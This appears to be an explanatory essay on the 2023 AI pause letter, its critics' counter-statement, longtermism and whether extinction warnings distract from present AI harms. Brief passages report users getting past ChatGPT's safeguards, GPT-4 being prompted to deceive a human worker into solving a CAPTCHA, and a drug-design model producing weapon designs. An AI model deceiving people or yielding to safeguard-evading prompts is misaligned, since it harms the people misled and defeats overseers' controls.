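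Suppose the head of a company says that its next model could threaten civilization. Anyone who believes this must also believe that the model will be extraordinarily capable. An investor may conclude that the company will be worth a fortune, and a business customer may conclude that the model can surely handle its accounts. A politician may think that only the company's engineers understand something so dangerous, and ask them to help write the rules. Speaking up also makes the company look responsible.

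A company risks little by warning of a catastrophe, because nobody can sue over one that has not happened. If an executive instead announced that the company underpays the people who filter its training data, or that its chatbot leaks personal information, the admission would invite lawsuits without making the product sound any better. So a company that wants to appear candid has a reason to talk about the grandest danger and keep quiet about the ordinary ones.

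Two months after the pause letter, executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Bender was still arguing in 2026 that companies' alarming statements are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that diverts attention from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

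The argument also raises a problem for the pause letter's evidence. FLI wrote in the letter's first sentence that "top AI labs" had acknowledged the risks, and later quoted OpenAI's suggestion that it might become important to limit the growth of computing power. The drafters presumably thought that companies would admit to a danger only if it was real. If the admission also works as publicity, it is much weaker evidence of danger.

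A claim that promotes a product can still be some evidence of what the product can do. An explosives maker that says its dynamite can bring down a building is advertising, but it is also telling the truth. Much therefore depends on whether the claims about AI are "unsubstantiated", as Bender says. If a product is as powerful as the company said, the warning deserves attention whatever the motive behind it.

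The advertising explanation also fits the pause letter poorly in one respect, since FLI does not sell language models and was asking the companies to stop training their next ones. A real pause would have cost those companies money. Bender could reply that the letter worked as advertising even if nobody intended it to, and that a letter from an independent nonprofit with famous signatories is better publicity than anything a company could say about itself. That reply is plausible, but a bad side effect would not make the letter's warning incorrect.

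### Where the four placed their emphasis

The four signed one text, but their priorities differed. Bender is a linguist, and much of her criticism is about words. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, which it does not, and traces how the idea has affected how society allocates resources. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether "AI" is dangerous, because the question lumps together unrelated products. In an opinion article for *Scientific American*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, also called for policy to draw on social science research, so that attention would stay on how people use the technology to hurt others.

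Gebru has paid more attention to the beliefs and money behind the race. In Truthdig's online discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres described a paper they were writing with Gebru about a group of ideologies that had influenced AI research. Gebru was mainly interested in their connection with eugenics, which may explain why the counter-statement's only footnote is on that subject. She shares Bender's dislike of describing AI in human terms, but gives a more practical reason. In an interview with The Markup, she said that calling models intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems, and that people should describe specific capabilities instead.

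Mitchell told TIME that she worried less about the technology than about an insular engineering culture that excludes women and people of color, so that engineers build systems with too narrow a range of human values in mind. She supported the aim of aligning systems with human values but thought companies were pursuing it in an oversimplified, mathematical way. She also complained that people exploit the different meanings of "learn" for machines and humans to make machines seem like humans.

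Mitchell's proposals leave more room for thinking about the future than the counter-statement does. In July 2023 she told a group of Democrats in Congress that predicting every harm from an AI system was like trying to "catch fish in the sea with bare hands" (*Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, 2023), but she did not conclude that developers should stop trying. Her Senate testimony, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists foresight among the things missing from the industry's approach, along with due diligence, transparency and rigorous measurement of data and models, and an AI safety researcher could agree with nearly all of that list.

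Reuters covered the views of these three but did not mention McMillan-Major.

In her own reply, Bender listed environmental damage from wasteful energy use among the real dangers. It was the first subject of the 2021 paper, but the four left it out of the list of present harms in their joint text, which begins with exploited workers and stolen data. That order may reflect DAIR's interest in labor, though none of the four explained it.

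### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The four wrote a short public statement rather than a formal argument, and they left some steps unstated. At its strongest, their case has seven premises, each of them factual, moral or strategic. The strategic premises concern which message or focus will lead to better results.

1. Factual: AI systems and the companies behind them are already doing serious harm.
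2. Factual: people cause these harms through choices about what to build and deploy, and regulation can change those choices.
3. Factual: "powerful digital minds" are imaginary, since nobody has built one or is close to doing so.
4. Moral: harm to people now should take priority over hypothetical harm in the future.
5. Moral: builders should answer for what their products do, and the people most affected should have a say.
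6. Strategic: describing these systems as minds makes people trust them too much and blame the machine instead of the company.
7. Strategic: public and political attention is limited, so the more of it goes to imagined machines, the less remains for present harms.

Conclusion: regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices, and should not organize their work around the threat of digital minds.

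The positive half of the conclusion, that regulators should act on present harms, depends only on the claims that these harms exist, that regulation can reduce them and that builders should be accountable for them. FLI could accept all of this and still stand by its letter.

The two sides disagree about the negative half, which depends on the claim that attention is limited. If governments can deal with exploited workers and dangerous future systems at the same time, even a strong case for helping the workers is no reason to ignore the future systems. Premise 7 is strategic, but it is also a prediction about how politicians, journalists and funders behave, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

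The case against the letter's focus on future AI also needs a reason to think that present harms deserve more attention. The simplest is that digital minds are imaginary, because nobody should spend scarce attention on a danger that does not exist. If that were false, the four researchers would have to rely on the moral claim that present harms come first. That claim would be much harder to defend if a catastrophe might be near, since the catastrophe would also kill the immigrants, artists and gig workers they wanted to protect. But they would not need to prove that such machines are impossible, only that the danger is so remote or unlikely that regulators can safely leave it for later.

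The claim about misleading language does not depend on whether attention is limited or the future danger is real, because describing today's chatbots as minds could be harmful either way. But this is an objection to FLI's wording, so a letter that warned of dangerous software without mentioning minds or humanlike intelligence would largely avoid it. Its authors would still have to answer the argument about attention.

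## How the letter's defenders answered, and the charge of longtermism

FLI posted its answers to critics on 31 March, the same day as the counter-statement. Without mentioning longtermism, its staff presented the letter as a response to systems that companies were already building, and said they shared most of the ethics researchers' concerns.

### FLI's answers of 31 March

The Future of Life Institute replied "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labor, weapons and environmental degradation as harms that AI systems "of any capacity" create, and thanked the scholars who had brought them to light. It called present harms and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and a companion directive on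 liability, a risk framework from the American standards agency, Federal Trade Commission action against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons.

The counter-statement called for companies to be liable for their products and for an end to exaggerated claims about AI. FLI had already worked on both, which an organization that cared only about the far future would have had little reason to do. But FLI drew up this list after being criticized, and the list still has gaps. It doesn't mention the artists whose work companies copy, and "adverse impact on labor" could mean lost jobs as easily as underpaid data workers. Calling two problems compatible also doesn't settle which should come first, or whether they compete for attention in practice.

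FLI answered the charge of hype by arguing that current systems already matched people at many tasks, that many leading laboratories were trying to build AGI, and that no law of nature prevented it. Its staff wrote, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but added that the consequences would be profound if they were right.

The second answer addressed readers who still thought AGI was hype, and it is the better reply to Bender because it doesn't rely on digital minds. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model meant for designing drugs could design new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. A man had reportedly killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These cases show that software can be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. But the proposed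 pause would not have covered them, since none involved a system more powerful than GPT-4.

FLI also thought the companies needed outside pressure because, in its view, they would like a pause but could not risk stopping alone. It believed a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. FLI answered Mitchell's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the total computation used to train a model was a good proxy. A pause could then apply above some threshold, which FLI did not specify.

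### A shared interest in control

The best argument for an alliance between the two communities predates the letter. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users got around its safeguards and made it give instructions for cooking methamphetamine or produce racist slurs. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that machines will kill them in twenty years should "get on the same side right away". He argued that both have the same problem because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and endorses this plea. He has worked in both fields but sympathizes mainly with AI safety.

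OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from producing slurs. If a company can't enforce a prohibition that simple, it has little hope of enforcing a complicated one on a far more capable system. Better methods of control would reduce both dangers, so the two camps could work on them together without first agreeing which is worse.

But Alexander's argument only covers harms that a company is trying to prevent. The counter-statement is mostly about what companies do on purpose, such as taking artists' work or paying people very little to filter disturbing text. A perfectly obedient model would not prevent this, and it might give its owner more power. The alliance makes sense for biased output or false medical advice, but the four authors would have had to set aside much of their case to join it on Alexander's terms.

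### What some of the signatories believed

Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, MIT students writing a paper for a course, asked some of the signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected emails from another MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, about 26%. They spoke with 21 people, and others filled in online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved how the paper represented them.

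Almost none of these people had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

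They signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought a public statement would get attention. Some hoped to influence the companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", which is close to FLI's reasoning about competitive pressure. Others hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said regulators would make a difference, though a thousand signatures would not. Many wanted to reach the public, and Vardi valued the letter as the first statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

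Their worries overlapped heavily with those in the counter-statement. Most mentioned lost jobs. They also talked about misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries, who spend hours a day on traumatic material for low pay and without psychological support. He was also one of the very few to bring up the environment.

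Struckman and Kupiec did not count how many contributors shared the letter's most extreme fears. In their summary, they deny that "a large majority" envisioned the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, which could mean that most people rejected it or that somewhat fewer than a large majority accepted it. The first reading is more likely, because they write elsewhere that "a few" shared FLI's focus on existential risk while many were far more preoccupied with present problems. They asked on their forms whether AGI would probably arrive within a lifetime and what made people nervous about AI, but not how likely a catastrophe was. James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few who shared FLI's focus, argued that nobody should build a powerful AI with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

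We cannot use this sample to estimate what share of all the signatories feared extinction, because it is small, it leans toward academics and MIT, and about three quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute. People who disagreed with parts of the letter may also have been more willing to explain themselves. But a few dozen answers are enough to refute the idea that anyone who signed must have accepted FLI's picture of the future.

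The interviews help FLI less than they first appear to. If many of the signatories, who did not write the letter, were mainly worried about jobs and misinformation, then FLI used their names to publicize a story about superhuman machines that was not their main concern. Mitchell made roughly this complaint when she said that the letter had put forward its supporters' priorities, except that even many of the supporters seem to have had other priorities.

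### FLI's ties to longtermism

FLI has ties to the longtermist movement. Tallinn, one of its founders, also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and was a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Fortune (2020) reported. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is in the letter's first footnote, directed the Oxford institute. FLI received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Open Philanthropy was a large funder close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and that gave rise to longtermism. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run database of advocacy groups, also lists the effective altruist charity Founders Pledge among FLI's funders.

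Musk's money has attracted too much attention. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about $4.2 million in 2021, but FLI's *Finances* describes a "major unconditional contribution" that year from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch puts Buterin's donation at $665.8 million, which would be about 160 times as large as Musk's. FLI says Buterin's donation helps guarantee its independence, and that it takes no money from large technology companies.

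Shared founders and donors suggest that longtermist ideas influenced FLI, but they don't show that the letter depends on those ideas. Its drafters worried about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilization. They did not appeal to trillions of future people, and someone who had never thought about the distant future could share all of those worries. The counter-statement plausibly explained why FLI cared about superhuman machines, but it did not identify a step in the letter's reasoning that fails without longtermism.

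Torres argued in an interview with Popular Science that longtermists had helped create the danger they were now warning about. They promoted AGI as something that would save humanity, billionaires believed them, companies started to build it, "and then suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". Tallinn's history lends this some support. He and Musk were both early investors in DeepMind, and Fortune traces the start of both men's fears about superhuman AI to that experience. But if Torres is right, the laboratories are racing to build something that worries even some of their early backers, and that is not a good reason to ignore the warning.

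### Gebru and Torres on the "TESCREAL bundle"

Torres and Gebru published their full argument in 2024 as a paper in the journal *First Monday*. They wanted to explain how AGI had become a dominant goal in AI research, and their answer was a family of seven overlapping movements whose initials spell "TESCREAL":

- **Transhumanism** aims to use technology to enhance the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism** is an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s, with an emphasis on endless growth and longer life.
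- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that self-improving machines will transform the world abruptly.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** here means an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

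Gebru and Torres traced these movements to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve human populations by controlling who had children. As Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper distinguishes this first wave from a second, in which new technologies such as genetic engineering replace control over breeding. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, as he was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society and popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres argued that the later movements still aimed to produce a superior kind of being, and that people influenced by them founded and financed the companies trying to build AGI.

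DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also argues that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", which produces systems that harm marginalized people and centralize power. It says the movement's members then use the language of safety to evade accountability. The paper doesn't accuse everyone in the field. A digest by Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these movements accepts all the views described, and that many AI workers don't know how close they are to them.

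The historical part of the argument is more convincing. Huxley's role is documented, and several of these movements share members, donors and a vocabulary. The link from that history to today's harms is much weaker. Stochastic Parrots, an earlier paper Gebru co-wrote, suggests a simpler explanation, since it blamed biased output on careless choices of training data. A company could make or avoid those choices whatever its view of transhumanism.

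The paper's recommendation does not depend on the history either. Gebru and Torres urged researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of a system that is supposed to know everything. An engineer can test translation software against a list of things it should get right, but nobody can write such a list for a system meant to do anything. Many AI safety researchers would accept that description of their problem and would disagree mainly about whether anybody can persuade the companies to stop.

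### Counting only people alive today

The simplest reply to the longtermism charge is that a catastrophe might come soon. Häggström notes that in 2020 the best-known forecast put the most likely date for AI that could transform the world about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid and has used it himself. But he now considers it needlessly roundabout in public debate, when people could just say that everyone alive, including everyone they love, might be killed within years. He also worries that talk of distant generations makes the problem sound less urgent.

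Shulman and Thornley (2024) quantified this reply in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* Both come from the movement under attack, since Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They asked whether the American government should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all, and used the method officials apply to road safety.

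1. They took their risk estimates for the next hundred years from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk for the century, equivalent to about 1.85% per decade.
2. They counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion. An American's risk of dying in one within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. This is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
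3. They proposed a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
4. They assumed that these measures would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives on average.
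5. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $7 million to $16.5 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Even at $7 million, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Officials count a future benefit for less than an immediate one. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and reduced it by 7% a year, the highest standard rate, which leaves $646 billion.

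The benefits exceed the costs by a wide margin. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Under assumptions the two consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley did not derive. They asked readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, which they called a low bar. The plan breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious version of the argument fails if they were too optimistic by a factor of two. The more generous versions can tolerate a considerably larger error.

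The total is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because nearly all the money goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allowed up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures, that spending pays for itself among living Americans if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 50,000. Someone who sees even a 1% chance of an AI disaster in that time should find this easy to accept, but someone who shares the counter-statement's view that the danger is imaginary has no reason to. Shulman and Thornley called the AI estimates "the most speculative" of the three. Ord's 10% comes from multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe.

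So the calculation answers the charge that concern about AI catastrophe requires longtermism. Someone who gives catastrophe a modest probability and has an ordinary concern for people now living has reason enough to worry. But the calculation does not show that the benefits of FLI's pause would have outweighed its harms. The $10 billion would pay for research and for work on rules, whereas a pause would also delay any benefits from the next models, and Shulman and Thornley did not estimate that loss. They warned that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures and consumer goods, though they had in mind something far more drastic than a six-month pause.

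They also conceded part of the critics' case. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting medical care and pensions to pay for underground refuges. They thought that voters would never accept this and that longtermists should not ask for it. Longtermists generally deny that they want to abandon the present. *Longtermism*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, rejects the claim that future people matter "to the total exclusion of the present generation". That is a fair answer to the counter-statement's word "ignores", but a person can reject total exclusion and still give present harms, such as the exploitation of workers, very low priority.

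### Whether an idea's origins matter

Häggström dismisses Gebru and Torres's history as "grievance archaeology", meaning pages spent digging up links to eugenics, racism and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. He doesn't explain what is wrong with that, but the usual objection is that an idea's origins can't show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation. Researchers use correlation to show that hiring software discriminates, and Galton's views don't make their results less reliable.

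Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of unfairly quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had said that machines replacing people as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres cut the last fourteen words of the sentence, in which Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. Häggström calls the cut malicious. Nobody can establish the motive from the quotation, but without the missing words Hinton sounds indifferent to the harms that Gebru studies.

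Häggström is not entirely consistent about this. He speculates that many AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because they see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He too is explaining a belief by the ideology of the people who hold it, and his explanation is no better as a refutation. In his favor, he labels it speculation and offers it only after arguing separately that the risk is real.

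A claim's origins do matter when readers have to take someone's word for it. Few people can judge for themselves how likely an AI catastrophe is, and FLI encouraged them to rely on experts when it wrote that "many of the world's leading AI scientists" thought AGI was achievable. If those experts belong to a movement that has looked forward to superhuman machines for decades, a reader may reasonably suspect that they believe in such machines more readily than the evidence warrants. That suspicion lowers the value of their testimony but doesn't affect their arguments.

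Torres also infers from the history that AI safety researchers cannot be trusted even when they ask for a slowdown. Torres expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think the technical problem is solved. Häggström once found this absurd but now sees some evidence for it. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept racing, and until about 2022 most safety researchers avoided even discussing a slowdown for fear of looking like enemies of technology. In its letter, FLI asked those laboratories to stop, which is a counterexample to the stronger form of the charge.

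### The question of who sets the priorities

Even if the case for taking AI catastrophe seriously doesn't depend on longtermism, Gebru and her co-authors could still object to how a small, well-funded network came to decide what the public should worry about. According to FLI, its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits, and the other signatories had no part in it until FLI asked them to sign. FLI said it was important for "all concerned stakeholders" to contribute, but its description of the drafting mentions no data workers, artists or other people already affected by AI.

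The research in the footnote was not fully independent of the campaign either. Tallinn helped fund Bostrom's institute and co-founded FLI. Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, which also gave FLI money. Such overlap is common in small fields with few donors, and it does not mean that funders dictated anyone's conclusions. But the "extensive research" FLI cited partly reflected earlier choices by some of the same funders about which questions deserved study. Researchers with less wealthy supporters had fewer chances to build a similarly extensive literature on their own questions.

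Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of digital media, made a related argument in *Prospect*, which DAIR quotes, that people would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude if justice and representation governed the conversation. Better evidence of existential risk would not fully answer his criticism of the agenda, because a community can be right about one danger and still have too much say over the rest of the agenda.

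However, the objection calls for a different remedy from the one in the counter-statement. If a narrow group has too much influence over which risks governments study, the solution is to bring in more people and more sources of money. Taking that group's main concern off the list would only replace one small group's priorities with another's. A government that accepted Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic could spend the $10 billion on AI safety and still give Gebru's artists and gig workers a vote on how to spend it.

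## Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from present harms

Gebru and her co-authors called visions of an AI apocalypse a dangerous distraction from harms that companies were already causing, and other critics repeated the charge in the months after the pause letter. Their argument implies that people would have done more about wrongful arrests, biased software or underpaid data workers if they had talked less about extinction. In large experiments, warnings about extinction did not consistently reduce the public's concern about present harms. There is much less evidence about donors and lawmakers, whose choices probably matter more to the people harmed.

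### The argument in print

Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) applied the argument to the pause letter in May 2023. In *No need to wait for the future*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, they wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI already affects.

The editors of *Nature* took up the argument in a June editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their two reasons. The first is that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build it, which brings technology companies more investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks.

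Hanna and Bender argued more specifically that regulators were being distracted. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in August 2023 and later retitled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in print, they wrote that corporate laboratories produce reports that look like science, "AI doomers" cite those reports, and regulators then turn to imaginary scenarios. Meanwhile, they said, landlords, courts and hospitals use software that discriminates, and employers use management software that cheats workers of their wages. Their main example of misdirected policy was a set of voluntary promises that AI executives made after meeting President Biden that summer. Hanna and Bender considered the promises toothless and thought the stated aim, to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks", hinted at an apocalypse. They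 did not show that the White House would otherwise have asked for anything about housing or wages.

These critics were making at least three different claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Money and research:** donors and scientists put resources into preventing a catastrophe that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- **Lawmakers' agendas:** officials spend their limited time on future dangers and neglect current ones.

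Attention to extinction risk could take government time away from present harms without reducing public concern about them. Voters might stay just as worried about biased software while their government spends a year preparing for rogue AI.

The word "distraction" also implies that the attention has gone somewhere less important. The philosopher Huw Price attacked this implication in the *Nature* editorial. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, the editors would have needed to be extraordinarily confident that the scientists who feared extinction were wrong. But Price did not deny that time and money are finite, and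 his principle only affects whether we should mind a shift in attention, not whether one has happened.

Critics who think the extinction risk is tiny would object more to its drawing attention from present harms. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* followed *Nature* in defending priority for present harms, on the ground that precursors of catastrophe such as "strategic misalignment" had not yet appeared. That reason could stop applying as systems change, but researchers can study whether attention has moved without first agreeing on the risk.

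### How one field can help or hurt its neighbor

Häggström explains the disagreement by describing two neighboring fields that draw on the same pool of attention and money. If the pool is fixed, one field can gain only what the other loses. But interest in one field may lead people to think the whole subject matters, so that the pool grows and some of the new money reaches the other field.

Suppose, with invented figures, that donors spend $100 million a year on the social effects of AI, of which $20 million goes to AI safety and $80 million to AI ethics. After a wave of warnings about extinction, they double the money for safety.

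| | Before | Fixed pool | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| AI ethics | $80 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| Share for AI ethics | 80% | 60% | 69% |

AI ethics gets more money whenever total funding grows by more than the extra money for safety, which here is $20 million. But its share of the total falls in both cases. An ethics researcher could therefore correctly complain that the field's share was shrinking, and a safety researcher could correctly reply that it had more money than ever.

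The example also shows why comparing budgets before and after the warnings isn't enough. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI a few months before the pause letter. Suppose this interest alone would have raised the ethics budget to $110 million. The warnings would then have cost the field $20 million, even though its budget rose from $80 million to $90 million.

Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from present harms probably depends on the resource. Front-page space in a newspaper and a legislature's days in session are nearly fixed in the short run. Funding and research staff can grow, because donors can move money from unrelated causes and universities can hire people who used to study something else.

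### What headlines did to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, cited Hanna and Bender's article as an example of the view they were testing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

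Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

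The table below gives the effect of the extinction headlines as the difference from the control group, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
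| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of ending humanity. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the other three rows should be negative, but most are positive. In the first study, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third study, participants overall rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

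The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. Their correction for this raised the result's p-value to 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Since the cutoff is only a convention, a drop of that size deserved another look.

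In the third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is very unlikely among those participants. Unlike the second study, the third had no British participants and asked people to rate every example of each kind of outcome rather than only one. Something peculiar to Britain could explain the difference, but chance is the simpler explanation.

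The experiments have other limits that more participants would not fix. Participants could rate every danger 9 out of 10, so their ratings don't show what people neglect when they have to choose, which is what the distraction argument is about. The control group had also lived through almost a year of news about extinction before the first experiment began, so the comparison shows only the effect of five more headlines. That may be much smaller than the effect of the whole public debate since March 2023. Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

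A much smaller experiment had a similar result. In 2023 Friedrich surveyed 82 people, students according to BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, and varied whether they first answered questions about AI safety or about AI bias. Friedrich reports in *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* that thinking about safety first did not lower participants' ratings of how serious bias was, or their support for policy or research funding to address it. Thinking about bias first did not lower concern about safety either. Participants who started with safety were more supportive of policy against bias, with a standardized effect of 0.23.

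This last result is weak. Three measures and two question orders make at least six comparisons, and if those were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. With roughly forty people in each group, the survey could also easily miss a modest distraction effect. Friedrich found a correlation of 0.28 between concern about safety and concern about bias. This shows that the two worries are not opposites in people's minds, but it would also appear if some students were simply more anxious about technology than others.

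There may be little public attention to divert. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and other well-publicized warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

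Around 60% of people tell pollsters that they are concerned about losing control of AI, but the concern doesn't seem to lead to much reading or campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to build public pressure for regulation, concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

They also pointed out that elites and institutions largely decide what happens to issues that voters do not rank highly. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. If elites and institutions largely decide AI policy, critics could concede the point about public concern without weakening their case much.

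### Grants, searches and research papers

Häggström relies on indicators that AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald compared before and after the warnings of spring 2023. The most direct indicator is funding. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the annual rate from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how quickly they would spend it.

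These figures show that donors did not abandon AI ethics as soon as they heard warnings about extinction, though the field may still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Foundations can take months to arrange a grant, so they may have decided on some of the August payments before the warnings. Ford was also already committed to this kind of work, and a donor without that commitment might have acted differently.

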